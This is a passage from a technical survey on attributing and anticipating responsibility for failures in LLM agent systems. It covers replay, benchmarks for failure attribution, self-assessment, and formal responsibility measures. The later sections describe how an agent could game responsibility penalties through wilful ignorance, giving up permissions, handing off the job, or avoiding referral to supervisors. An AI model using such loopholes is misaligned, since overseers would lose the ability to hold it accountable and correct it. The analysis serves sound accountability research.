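The guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so the set for any one incident does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The guarantee also requires cases with known counterfactuals, which exist for an emulator but not for a company's live database. A language model decided what counted as an adequate match. The method suits systems that operators can simulate closely and question often better than it suits a single unusual accident.

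### What cannot be replayed

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed to the result. They add that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit what anyone can restore. ReplayRCA avoids these limits for refunds and e-mails because its shop is simulated. Shah explicitly excludes real tools with side effects.

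An engineer can still replay an irreversible act in a copy of the system if someone saved its state beforehand. After a deletion, that state may be missing. If backups preserve only part of a database, the engineer can replay only that part, so the incidents with the greatest losses may be the hardest to test.

Human reactions are harder to restore than files. An operator who has watched the records disappear cannot decide again as if they were still there. A language model could play the operator, but the replay would then test the model's behaviour instead of the operator's. Markets raise the same difficulty with many more people. Replaying a trading agent's episode with a different order but the same recorded prices assumes that nobody would have reacted to the change. This assumption may be harmless for a small order but badly wrong for one large enough to move the price.

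An engineer can sometimes avoid having to predict what people would have done by testing every response they could have made. In the backup case, the engineer can restore the server, take the backup, and try both running the migration and delaying it. If the data survive either way, the engineer does not need to know which the operator would have chosen.

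## Whether language-model agents judge it correctly

Replays need a saved state, a safe copy of the system and often hundreds of runs. Many teams will instead ask a language model to read the log, which takes a single request. The model must then predict what a replay would have shown. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from failure attribution, the task of naming the agent or step that made a run fail.

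### Reading a failed run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that many later studies use. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Experts read each log and marked one responsible agent and one "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

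Later studies report higher scores. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task with larger general models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on part of the same benchmark. In the table, the first three judges come from the 2025 comparison and the next three from the 2026 one. The shorter runs average nine steps and the longer ones 29.

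| Judge | Shorter runs, right agent | Shorter runs, right step | Longer runs, right agent | Longer runs, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 21.9% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
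| Random guess | – | at least 11% | – | at least 3% |

The two studies used different prompts and selected runs differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The 2026 percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If those were the sizes, Opus 4.8 found the correct step in just one more of the longer runs than Opus 5 did. Still, the best of these models named the wrong step in almost half of the shorter runs and about three in five of the longer ones. The comparison doesn't include the newest models from either company.

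Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in 36%. The step matters more for a judgment about prevention, because a claim like "The browsing agent could have prevented this" is hard to check unless the judge also says which of the agent's actions should have been different.

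A judge's answer can also depend on how it reads the log. *CatchBench* (2026) compares showing a model the whole log at once with having it find the step at fault by repeatedly halving the log. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each scored the same with both methods, but each picked the same step both times in only about half of the runs. An investigator who switched methods would therefore often get a different answer, and could not tell this from the overall scores.

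Some methods ask the model to reason explicitly about alternatives. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a language model to map which steps depend on which, write corrected versions of the steps up to a certain point, and predict how the run would then have ended. This improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. But the steps after that point stay as recorded, even though real agents would have responded to the corrections. The model also receives the correct answer to the task, which the original agents did not have.

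Zheng and colleagues suspected that models contain more information about the mistake than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers to find the faulty step from the internal activations of small models. On the shorter runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given the best prompt found the right step 14% of the time, while the classifier found it 48% of the time. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They then raised the model's own accuracy to 30% by strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer.

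Part of the gap may arise because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. The classifier may have learned what labelled steps tend to look like without detecting whether they were mistakes.

### High scores without checking anything

Xu and Gao (2026) tested for this kind of shortcut in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In one of their examples, an agent playing a text game says that a book is ready to be placed before it has found one. To recognise the mistake, a judge has to compare that statement with an earlier step, which shows that the book isn't there. Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that can't make this kind of comparison because it scores the words of each step separately.

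Their main test used *Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replay the start of a successful run exactly, then inject an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep only the errors that make the run fail, so they know which step caused the failure without asking experts.

In 311 runs of the text-game agent, the word classifier found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole log, found it in 56% to 59% of runs. In 3,276 runs of another agent, the classifier found 95% of the errors using only the agent's written reasoning. The injected errors are evidently worded differently from ordinary steps.

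The text-game runs contained an even simpler clue to the faulty step. In 310 of the 311, the log included the agent's reasoning up to that step and none afterwards, because of how the benchmark resumed the run after the injection. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. They then filled the blank reasoning after the error with plausible text about the task, leaving the error where it was. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

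The untrained judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points without the agent's written reasoning. Judges that rely so heavily on this reasoning may do badly when it is brief or misleading.

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Given Xu and Gao's results, a nearly perfect score on such runs is weak evidence that a judge can find mistakes elsewhere.

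Failures that agents produce on their own are a better guide to real incidents. Xu and Gao compared the two kinds on another benchmark, AFTraj. The word classifier here processes one turn at a time, while the activation classifier uses the internal activations of a small Qwen model that has processed all the turns so far.

| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 injected failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
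| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Word classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Activation classifier | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier tie overall only because of the test's mix of injected and natural failures. On natural failures, both general models did much better than either classifier. The subject matter may explain part of this, since all the coding failures were injected and most natural failures came from other kinds of task. But the activation classifier did poorly on natural failures, which is a reason for caution about the "knows-but-won't-say" gap, because the evidence for that gap comes from a similar method.

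A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a judge can identify the full set of agents at fault. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 was right in 20.7% of cases and the rule in 1.5%. Exact-set scoring is needed to test whether a judge can find the smallest group that could have prevented an outcome, because the partial-credit score barely penalises a judge for accusing bystanders.

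### Mistake steps and preventable steps

Even a judge with perfect scores might still not know what an agent could have prevented. The decisive error is a step where a better action would have led to success, with everyone free to respond afterwards. This definition is closest to the reading of "could have prevented" that accounts for how the others would have responded, but it differs from that reading in several ways.

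The first difference is that the label marks only one step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three benchmarks in which every failed run has exactly one decisive error and one responsible agent. On h3, the maintenance agent and the operator could each have prevented the loss, but such a benchmark would count only one of them as the correct answer. The training data for CoEvo-RSI exclude any run with more than one error. MP-Bench, which *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes, is an exception because it accepts several plausible steps.

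Choosing the earliest step can hide later chances to prevent a failure. In one of AgenTracer's examples, a team of agents must find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. At step 2, a browsing agent fetches a file with the wrong date, and at step 6, a coding agent hits an error. The trained judge correctly names step 2. But if the coding agent could have checked the file's date, it could also have prevented the wrong answer.

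*Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points in each of 1,794 coding-agent runs: the decisive error, the point where the error becomes irreversible, and the first visible sign of failure. Between the first two points, the agent could still have saved the run. A judge that named a step in this window would have found a real chance to prevent the failure, but a benchmark that accepts only the decisive error would mark the answer wrong.

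Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues allow for this by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which works if the failure has degrees. But if two factories each dump 20 kg of pollutant and either amount alone kills the fish, stopping only one factory saves no fish, so this method can't choose between them. A benchmark that requires one responsible step per run cannot represent a responsibility gap.

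*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a benchmark labeled by people who read each log and judge which correction would have worked, without trying it. Because some logs run to more than a hundred steps, these annotators first see suggestions from language models. A model's agreement with their labels may therefore partly measure its agreement with other models.

AgenTracer bases its labels on replays. A language model goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes one corrected action per step. AgenTracer labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the mistake. Shah repeats each change many times, but AgenTracer tries each correction only once, so a lucky success at a harmless step can end the search before it reaches the real mistake.

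As in CausalFlow, the model that proposes the corrections is given the right answer to the task, so it can suggest an action the agent had no reason to choose. An agent may then be labeled at fault even though the knowledge clause would excuse it.

The injected errors in Who&When Pro avoid most of these problems. Before the error was injected, the agent had chosen an action at that step that led to success, so a better action existed and the agent was able to choose it. However, injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

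### Judging its own actions

An agent that assesses itself has to imagine what the other action would have led to. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, measured how imagining results affects a decision that has not yet been made. They used a text game about finding and moving household objects, in which a planning program can compute the best action exactly. At each of 1,590 decision points, a language model rated four possible actions, including one that could not be carried out. Chen and Chen varied only the note that accompanied each action. The table shows how often the model gave the best action the highest rating.

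| Note about each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction of the result | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| The true result with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

True notes helped the models and false ones hurt them, so the models did use the notes. The models' own predictions made almost no difference, mainly because they were bad at predicting whether an action would take effect at all. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. The two larger models recognised more of the impossible actions, but mostly ones they had already rated lowest.

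"I could have taken a backup" is true only if the backup command would have worked, so judging it requires the same kind of prediction. A model with Llama's tendencies would usually predict that the command would have worked.

The predictions were more useful over whole games. Qwen won 81.3% of games without them and 90.3% with them, about the same as when it was given the true results (88.8%). But two thirds of the target objects it imagined were not where it imagined them. A note that only repeated what the agent had already seen at each place produced two thirds of the improvement. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating the agent's beliefs when it had to choose.

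That is a serious problem for self-assessment. Suppose the maintenance agent skipped the backup because it wrongly believed the disk was full. If it later imagines taking the backup, it will probably imagine a full disk and report that it could not have prevented the loss. A different model may help, since predictions written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points. The experiments tested one-step predictions by fairly small models, so stronger models may raise accuracy more.

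Knowing the outcome creates another risk. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied agents that write lessons for their own later use. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, and a long record showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The experiment scripted a run with one of the tools, including whether it succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model, given the full record, chose a tool for the next run.

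When the better tool had failed by chance, agents that read a lesson written about the failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. They chose it 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson therefore did more damage than the failure alone.

The effect was much larger where the record did not state that failures were independent, but a smaller effect remained where it did. Without that statement, a reader could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a lasting fault, so switching tools was not clearly a mistake. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no measurable effect of this kind.

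Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, let failures caused by chance affect their later choices. For the three Claude and two GPT models, any such effect was below 10 percentage points. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction lowered it to 3.1%. That instruction was the same after success and failure, and it allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

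An agent can correctly judge that it could have prevented a failure and still draw the wrong lesson. Suppose it chooses a tool that succeeds 90% of the time over one that succeeds 60% of the time, and the tools fail independently. If the chosen tool fails, there is a 60% chance that the other would have worked. The agent can truthfully say that the other tool would probably have avoided this failure, but it would be wrong to conclude that it should have used that tool. It chose the action with the lowest risk, so it did nothing wrong by the minimising test for risk. An agent is more likely to make this mistake if its self-review records only "I could have prevented it".

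Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues replicated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. The language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. This is a bad sign for using them to review incidents, because the reviewer almost always knows the outcome.

People tend to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Nakayashiki, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models attribute failures differently as actor and as observer. None of the definitions of "could have prevented" depends on who is judging, so a reviewer can test an agent by showing it the same log twice, once as its own and once as another agent's. Any systematic difference between the answers is an error.

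Claims about what would have changed the agent's own decision can also be tested directly. Suppose the agent says that it would have taken the backup if the disk warning had been at the top of the log. An engineer can move the warning, run the agent many times and count how often it takes the backup. On Beckers's account of sampling, that frequency estimates the right answer to the counterfactual question. The agent fails the test if the change it names makes no difference. It can also name a change far larger than necessary, such as an explicit order to take a backup. That claim would be true but would explain little about why the agent skipped the backup.

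### Judging short stories

Models do better when a few sentences contain all the relevant facts. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys tests of causal reasoning. Advanced models score very well on CRASS, a set of questions about what would have happened if one stated event had not occurred. They also accurately choose the more plausible cause of an event in a short passage. They do much worse on CRAB, which asks how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event in a longer text.

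Incident logs resemble CRAB more than CRASS because they are long, several agents contribute to the result, and some relevant facts may be missing. Zhao and colleagues warn that success on CRASS does not imply reliable counterfactual reasoning in such situations.

The survey also describes opposite biases in two model families. GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, perhaps because writers often use phrases like "led to" but rarely point out that two events are unrelated. Qwen models often did not name a cause even when the passage contained enough evidence. When judging an incident, a model with the first bias would tend to blame too many agents, and one with the second too few.

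CRAB uses degrees of causation because people often treat causation as a matter of degree. Human opinion is therefore a reasonable standard for how a model should describe causes to people, but a poor one for whether an outcome was preventable, because hindsight also shifts people's judgments.

### A test with the definitions as the answer key

The formal definitions offer a better standard. None of the benchmarks above distinguishes the guarantee reading from the others-fixed reading, but the factory cases are enough to sketch a test that does.

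Suppose each of two factories, A and B, holds either 10 or 20 kg of pollutant and dumps all of it or none. It again takes 15 kg to kill the fish, so they die in 8 of the 16 possible combinations. For each of those 8, a model must answer whether A could have prevented the death, once under each reading, with the reading spelled out in plain words. A short program computes the correct answers.

A model could do fairly well on such a test while judging the wrong thing:

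| What the model actually judges | Score on the guarantee question | Score on the others-fixed question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers "no") | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Whether A dumped | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Whether A's action guaranteed the death | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| The guarantee reading | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| The others-fixed reading | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A model that confused the two readings would still judge 7 of the 8 cases correctly, because the readings differ only when both factories hold 20 kg and A alone dumps. The test therefore needs many versions of that case, scored separately. This follows Xu and Gao's advice to report how a judge does on the cases that a shortcut gets wrong.

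Small changes to the wording would test for the other errors:

- **Knowledge.** The story adds that A knew only that B held either 10 or 20 kg. A could then never *knowingly* have guaranteed the fish's survival, so three "yes" answers on the guarantee reading become "no".
- **Hindsight.** The test asks, before anyone acts, whether A has an action that rules out the death. By the Fairness axiom, the answer must match the later answer about prevention. A model that says "no" beforehand and "yes" afterwards has let the outcome change its judgment.
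- **Self and other.** Half of the stories say "you control factory A", and the other half say that another agent does.
- **Surface.** The same structure appears as cleanup agents deleting copies of a file, with new names and numbers each time, so that a model can't rely on having seen the river story.

Such a test gives the model the rule that determines the outcome, which a real log does not. Runs with injected errors could test whether the model can judge outcomes without being given the rule. The model would read the log and predict how often a specific replacement action succeeds, and researchers would check the prediction against replays with a placebo. An agent that passed the first test and failed the second would understand what "could have prevented" means but not how its environment works.

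## Using the judgment when planning

An agent that can judge what it could have prevented can use that judgment before it acts, to avoid plans that might leave it responsible for harm. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to bring something about or prevent it, such as the maintenance agent's duty to keep the data safe tonight. Backward-looking responsibility is accountability for something that has happened, and the definitions of "could have prevented" describe this kind. An agent *anticipates* responsibility when it works out that a plan could leave it with backward-looking responsibility.

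### Plans that could leave an agent responsible

In this model, a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. The agent knows what every action does, but it may be unsure of the starting state and does not know the other agents' plans. It anticipates responsibility for an outcome under a plan if it would be responsible in at least one possible starting state, for at least one combination of the other agents' plans.

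This works with several kinds of backward-looking responsibility. Active responsibility means the agent deliberatively saw to the outcome, and passive responsibility means it could have prevented the outcome, holding the others' actions fixed. Contributive responsibility requires that the agent belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without the agent's own, which is close to the NESS test. When three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, none of them is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible.

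The main example is a self-driving car at a junction. A second car may or may not have crossed already. In each of two steps, a car can move or wait, and the cars collide if both try to cross in the same step. If both move at once, the first car is passively responsible for the collision, because it could have waited one step. Waiting first and then moving could also cause a collision, since the other car might do the same. The first car anticipates no responsibility for a collision only if it plans to wait in both steps. But that plan guarantees that it never crosses, so it anticipates active responsibility for that failure.

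When suitable plans exist, agents that cannot communicate can coordinate by avoiding anticipated responsibility. Suppose each of two factories has enough pollutant to kill the fish by itself. A factory that plans to dump anticipates passive responsibility, because the other might hold back, and then the first factory's dumping alone would kill the fish. A factory that plans to hold back anticipates none. If both choose plans without anticipated responsibility, the fish live, although neither factory could have guaranteed this alone. The guarantee reading may suit an agent's report on the past, but it gives the factories no guidance in planning, because on that reading neither is responsible whatever it does.

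Parker and colleagues prove in general that if every agent follows a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for an outcome, the outcome does not happen unless it was inevitable. To see why, suppose it happened but was avoidable. Then the outcome is guaranteed when every agent's action is fixed, but not when none is. If we let the agents' actions vary, adding one agent at a time, there is a first agent whose addition ends the guarantee. For some behaviour of the agents added before it, that agent's action decides whether the outcome happens. It therefore anticipated passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

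The result doesn't help when every plan carries some anticipated responsibility. The two people who look after a plant face this problem because the plant dies if both water it or neither does.

Checking one plan for anticipated passive responsibility is NP-complete. A certificate consists of a starting state, plans for the other agents and a better plan for the agent. Anticipating contributive responsibility is also NP-complete, because the two kinds coincide beforehand and there is no need to search for the right group. For attributing contributive responsibility afterwards, the best bound that Parker and colleagues give is the higher class Σ2.

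Checking responsibility takes more computation when a strategy reacts to events. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates passive responsibility exactly when its strategy does not dominate some alternative. Checking this is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula for the outcome, but 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the description of how the environment may behave.

### Several goals at once

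The car at the junction has two conflicting goals, crossing and avoiding a collision. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) let an agent rank its goals and compare strategies by the worst set of failures it could have avoided. They prove that minimising passive responsibility in this way is the same as minimising regret, which here means how much better the agent could have done given what the others did. If avoiding a collision ranks above crossing, the car should wait, although two cars that both reason this way may wait forever.

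Sets of failures matter because an agent may be able to avoid any one failure in a set but not all of them. If a cleaning robot had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and did neither, it is responsible for each failure but not for the pair.

As with best-effort strategies, an agent has an excuse if its strategy would have done better than an accuser's proposed alternative had the others behaved differently. When such excuses count, the strategies that minimise responsibility are exactly those that no other strategy dominates. Parker and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which requires the agent's possible advantage to be at least as large as the accuser's, but rejected it because it can make one strategy preferable to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

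### Trading reward against a share of responsibility

An agent can't work out from a yes-or-no answer how much of a faster plan's benefit to give up to avoid responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) uses the Shapley value to give each agent a numerical share of responsibility. For a group A, let v(A) be the lowest probability of harm that everyone outside A could achieve while A's members keep to their chosen strategies. An agent's share is the average rise in v when it joins the group, across all possible joining orders.

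For the maintenance agent a and the operator o, the agent's share is

½(v({a}) − v(∅)) + ½(v({a, o}) − v({o}))

Suppose the agent skips the backup, the operator runs the migration, and a backup would have failed 20% of the time.

| Who keeps to their choice | Best response of the others | Risk of loss, v |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | delay the migration | 0 |
| the agent (skip) | delay the migration | 0 |
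| the operator (run) | take a backup | 0.2 |
| both | none | 1 |

The agent's share is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the operator's is ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.6. The operator's share is larger because delaying would certainly have saved the data. If backups never failed, each share would be 0.5. The shares always add up to the actual risk minus the lowest risk that all the agents could have achieved together.

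To choose a strategy, each agent maximises

expected reward − λ × its share of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility counts. Suppose skipping the backup saves the agent time worth 1, running the migration tonight is worth 3 to the operator, and every other action is worth nothing. If the agent takes the backup and the operator runs the migration, the operator's share is 0.2 and the agent's is zero. If the operator delays, both shares are zero. A pair of actions is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side gains by changing only its own action.

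| λ | Stable pairs of actions |
|---|---|
| 2 | skip and run |
| 4 | backup and run |
| 6 | backup and run; skip and delay |

With λ at 2, the agent still gains by skipping, because 1 − 2 × 0.4 is positive. The data are lost even though both sides count the penalty for responsibility. The result depends on λ, and the framework does not determine its value.

The framework includes a logic for statements about probabilities, rewards and shares, and checking whether a model satisfies such a statement is in PSPACE. A program can go through the groups one at a time, keeping only the running total in memory, but it may take a long time because there are exponentially many groups. The paper also gives a proof that computing equilibria is in PSPACE when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states. This proof is less secure because it assumes that v changes linearly with the probabilities in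 an agent's strategy. In the plant case, if one person waters with probability x, the other can reduce the risk to the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is not linear in x.

### The reward for not knowing

Shares like these can also encourage an agent to make itself less capable. In the framework's example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Their shares are 0.64 and 0.24, since the first car was better able to prevent the crash. If the first car's brakes were as poor as the second's, its share would fall to 0.32, so a manufacturer could lower its car's share by fitting worse brakes.

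Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that dividing blame by the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, a similar measure that weighs all groups equally, may assign agents too much blame. Their own method avoids both faults but assigns too little.

Adding the knowledge clause creates another incentive of this kind. For one agent, the condition that Gladyshev and colleagues use is

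φ ∧ Y∃d K_a[d]¬φ

An agent is responsible for a harm φ if φ happened and, one step earlier, the agent had an action d that it knew would prevent φ. Because d has to work in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, greater ignorance can remove responsibility but never add it.

Suppose that in the two-disk case the agent can test the disks at 8 pm and write to one of them at 9 pm. If it tests them and then skips the backup, it is responsible for the loss. If it skips both, it is not responsible, because at 9 pm it knew of no action that would save the data. Testing the disks and then writing to the working one also avoids responsibility, but takes longer. If a developer penalises only responsibility, the agent has no reason to prefer this plan to skipping both steps, and any value placed on speed favours skipping them. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes has another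 reason not to test, because a mistake counts against it if it knew which disk worked.

Besides remaining ignorant, the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving itself unable to act, because the condition also requires an available action. It could give up its permission to write backups before 9 pm, or pass the job to another program so that it has nothing to decide when the backup is due.

Courts have seen people use the first of these tactics. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, which applies when a firm is aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. In its example, a manager tells the compliance team not to run new checks until the next audit, and the firm is later found to have processed transactions that broke sanctions. A court can then treat the order not to check as a substitute for the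 knowledge the firm lacked.

### Applying the test to the earlier decision

The loophole exists because the condition covers only the last decision. The repair is to ask the same question about the decision not to look:

φ ∧ YY∃d K_a[d] ∃e K_a[e]¬φ

Two steps before the harm, the agent could take an action d, and it knew that after d it would have an action e that it would know ruled out the harm. Here d is testing the disks and e is writing to the one that works. The order of the symbols matters because at 8 pm no single e would rule out the harm in both situations, but the agent knew that the test would show it which e to choose.

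An agent is responsible under the repaired test if it meets either the original condition or the two-step one. In each row of the table, the migration runs and the data are lost.

| What the agent does at 8 pm | What happens at 9 pm | Responsible, last decision only | Responsible, repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests the disks | it skips the backup | yes | yes |
| does not test them | it skips the backup | no | yes |
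| gives up its permission | it cannot take a backup | no | yes |
| passes the job on | the other program skips the backup | no | yes |

Definitions based on complete strategies already have this effect because they treat the test and the backup as one plan. The two-step formula shows which earlier decision made the agent responsible.

### How far back to go

The repair covers one more decision, and an agent can evade it by becoming ignorant one decision earlier. If the agent never reads the manual, it may not know that testing the disks would identify the working one. The two-step condition is then false, and a three-step condition is needed to cover the decision not to read. In general, let

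C₀ = ¬φ

C_n = ∃d K_a[d] C_{n−1}

and let the agent be responsible if φ is true and C_n was true n steps earlier, for some n. This has no natural stopping point except the first moment in the model, which the modeller chooses. A review that starts at 8 pm may excuse an agent that a review starting at noon would not.

Ignorance might supply a stopping point. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds a logic on the philosopher Rik Peels's account of which kinds of ignorance fully excuse someone. A father who gives his daughter a chocolate bar that a stranger has poisoned is blameless if nothing suggested the danger. He is partly to blame if he had heard that someone was poisoning chocolate nearby and saw that the bar was open. On this account, never having considered a danger, or believing that it was absent, can be a full excuse, but suspending judgment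 about it cannot.

This would stop the chain at the point before the agent first had the danger in mind. An agent would have to answer for not testing only if it had thought about disk failure, for example because it had read a disk warning. But an agent could then escape responsibility by never thinking about dangers, and a developer could train it that way. A better stopping point is when the evidence available to the agent first gave it reason to suspect a problem, whether or not it noticed. Reviewers would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough.

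The repaired test can also require too much checking. It holds an agent responsible for skipping a check that the agent knew would have revealed how to prevent the harm, however unlikely the harm was and however long the check would have taken. An agent that tried to avoid all such responsibility might spend the night checking disks, cables and power supplies and never finish its work. The agent can limit its checking by weighing the time a check takes against the loss it might prevent. If losing the data would mean 1,000 minutes of extra work and a check takes five minutes, the check is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of loss by more than 0.5 percentage points. In the two-disk case, it reduces the risk by 50 points if the migration is certain to run. Checking a cable that almost never fails would waste time.

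In other cases the test is too lenient. If checking the disks identifies the working one only 90% of the time, the agent cannot know that checking will lead to a safe action, so under the test it is excused for not checking. Replacing "rules out the harm" with "lowers the risk", as in the tests for responsibility for risk, would fix this but would require even more checking.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes want an agent to refer a decision to someone else. Suppose the agent knows how to save the data but asks the operator for permission first, and the operator refuses. Under the repaired test, the agent is responsible for the loss because it could have acted without asking. Penalising it for this would encourage it to keep decisions away from the people meant to supervise it. The test therefore needs an exception for referring a decision to someone with the authority to make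 it, provided the agent also tells them what it knows.

Forward-looking responsibility is one way to settle these limits in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the duties someone had beforehand determine what they can be responsible for afterwards. A developer could give the maintenance agent a duty to test the disks before each backup and report any failure to the operator. A review would then follow the chain back only as far as those duties. This keeps the checking finite, but it excuses the agent for any danger the developer did not foresee.
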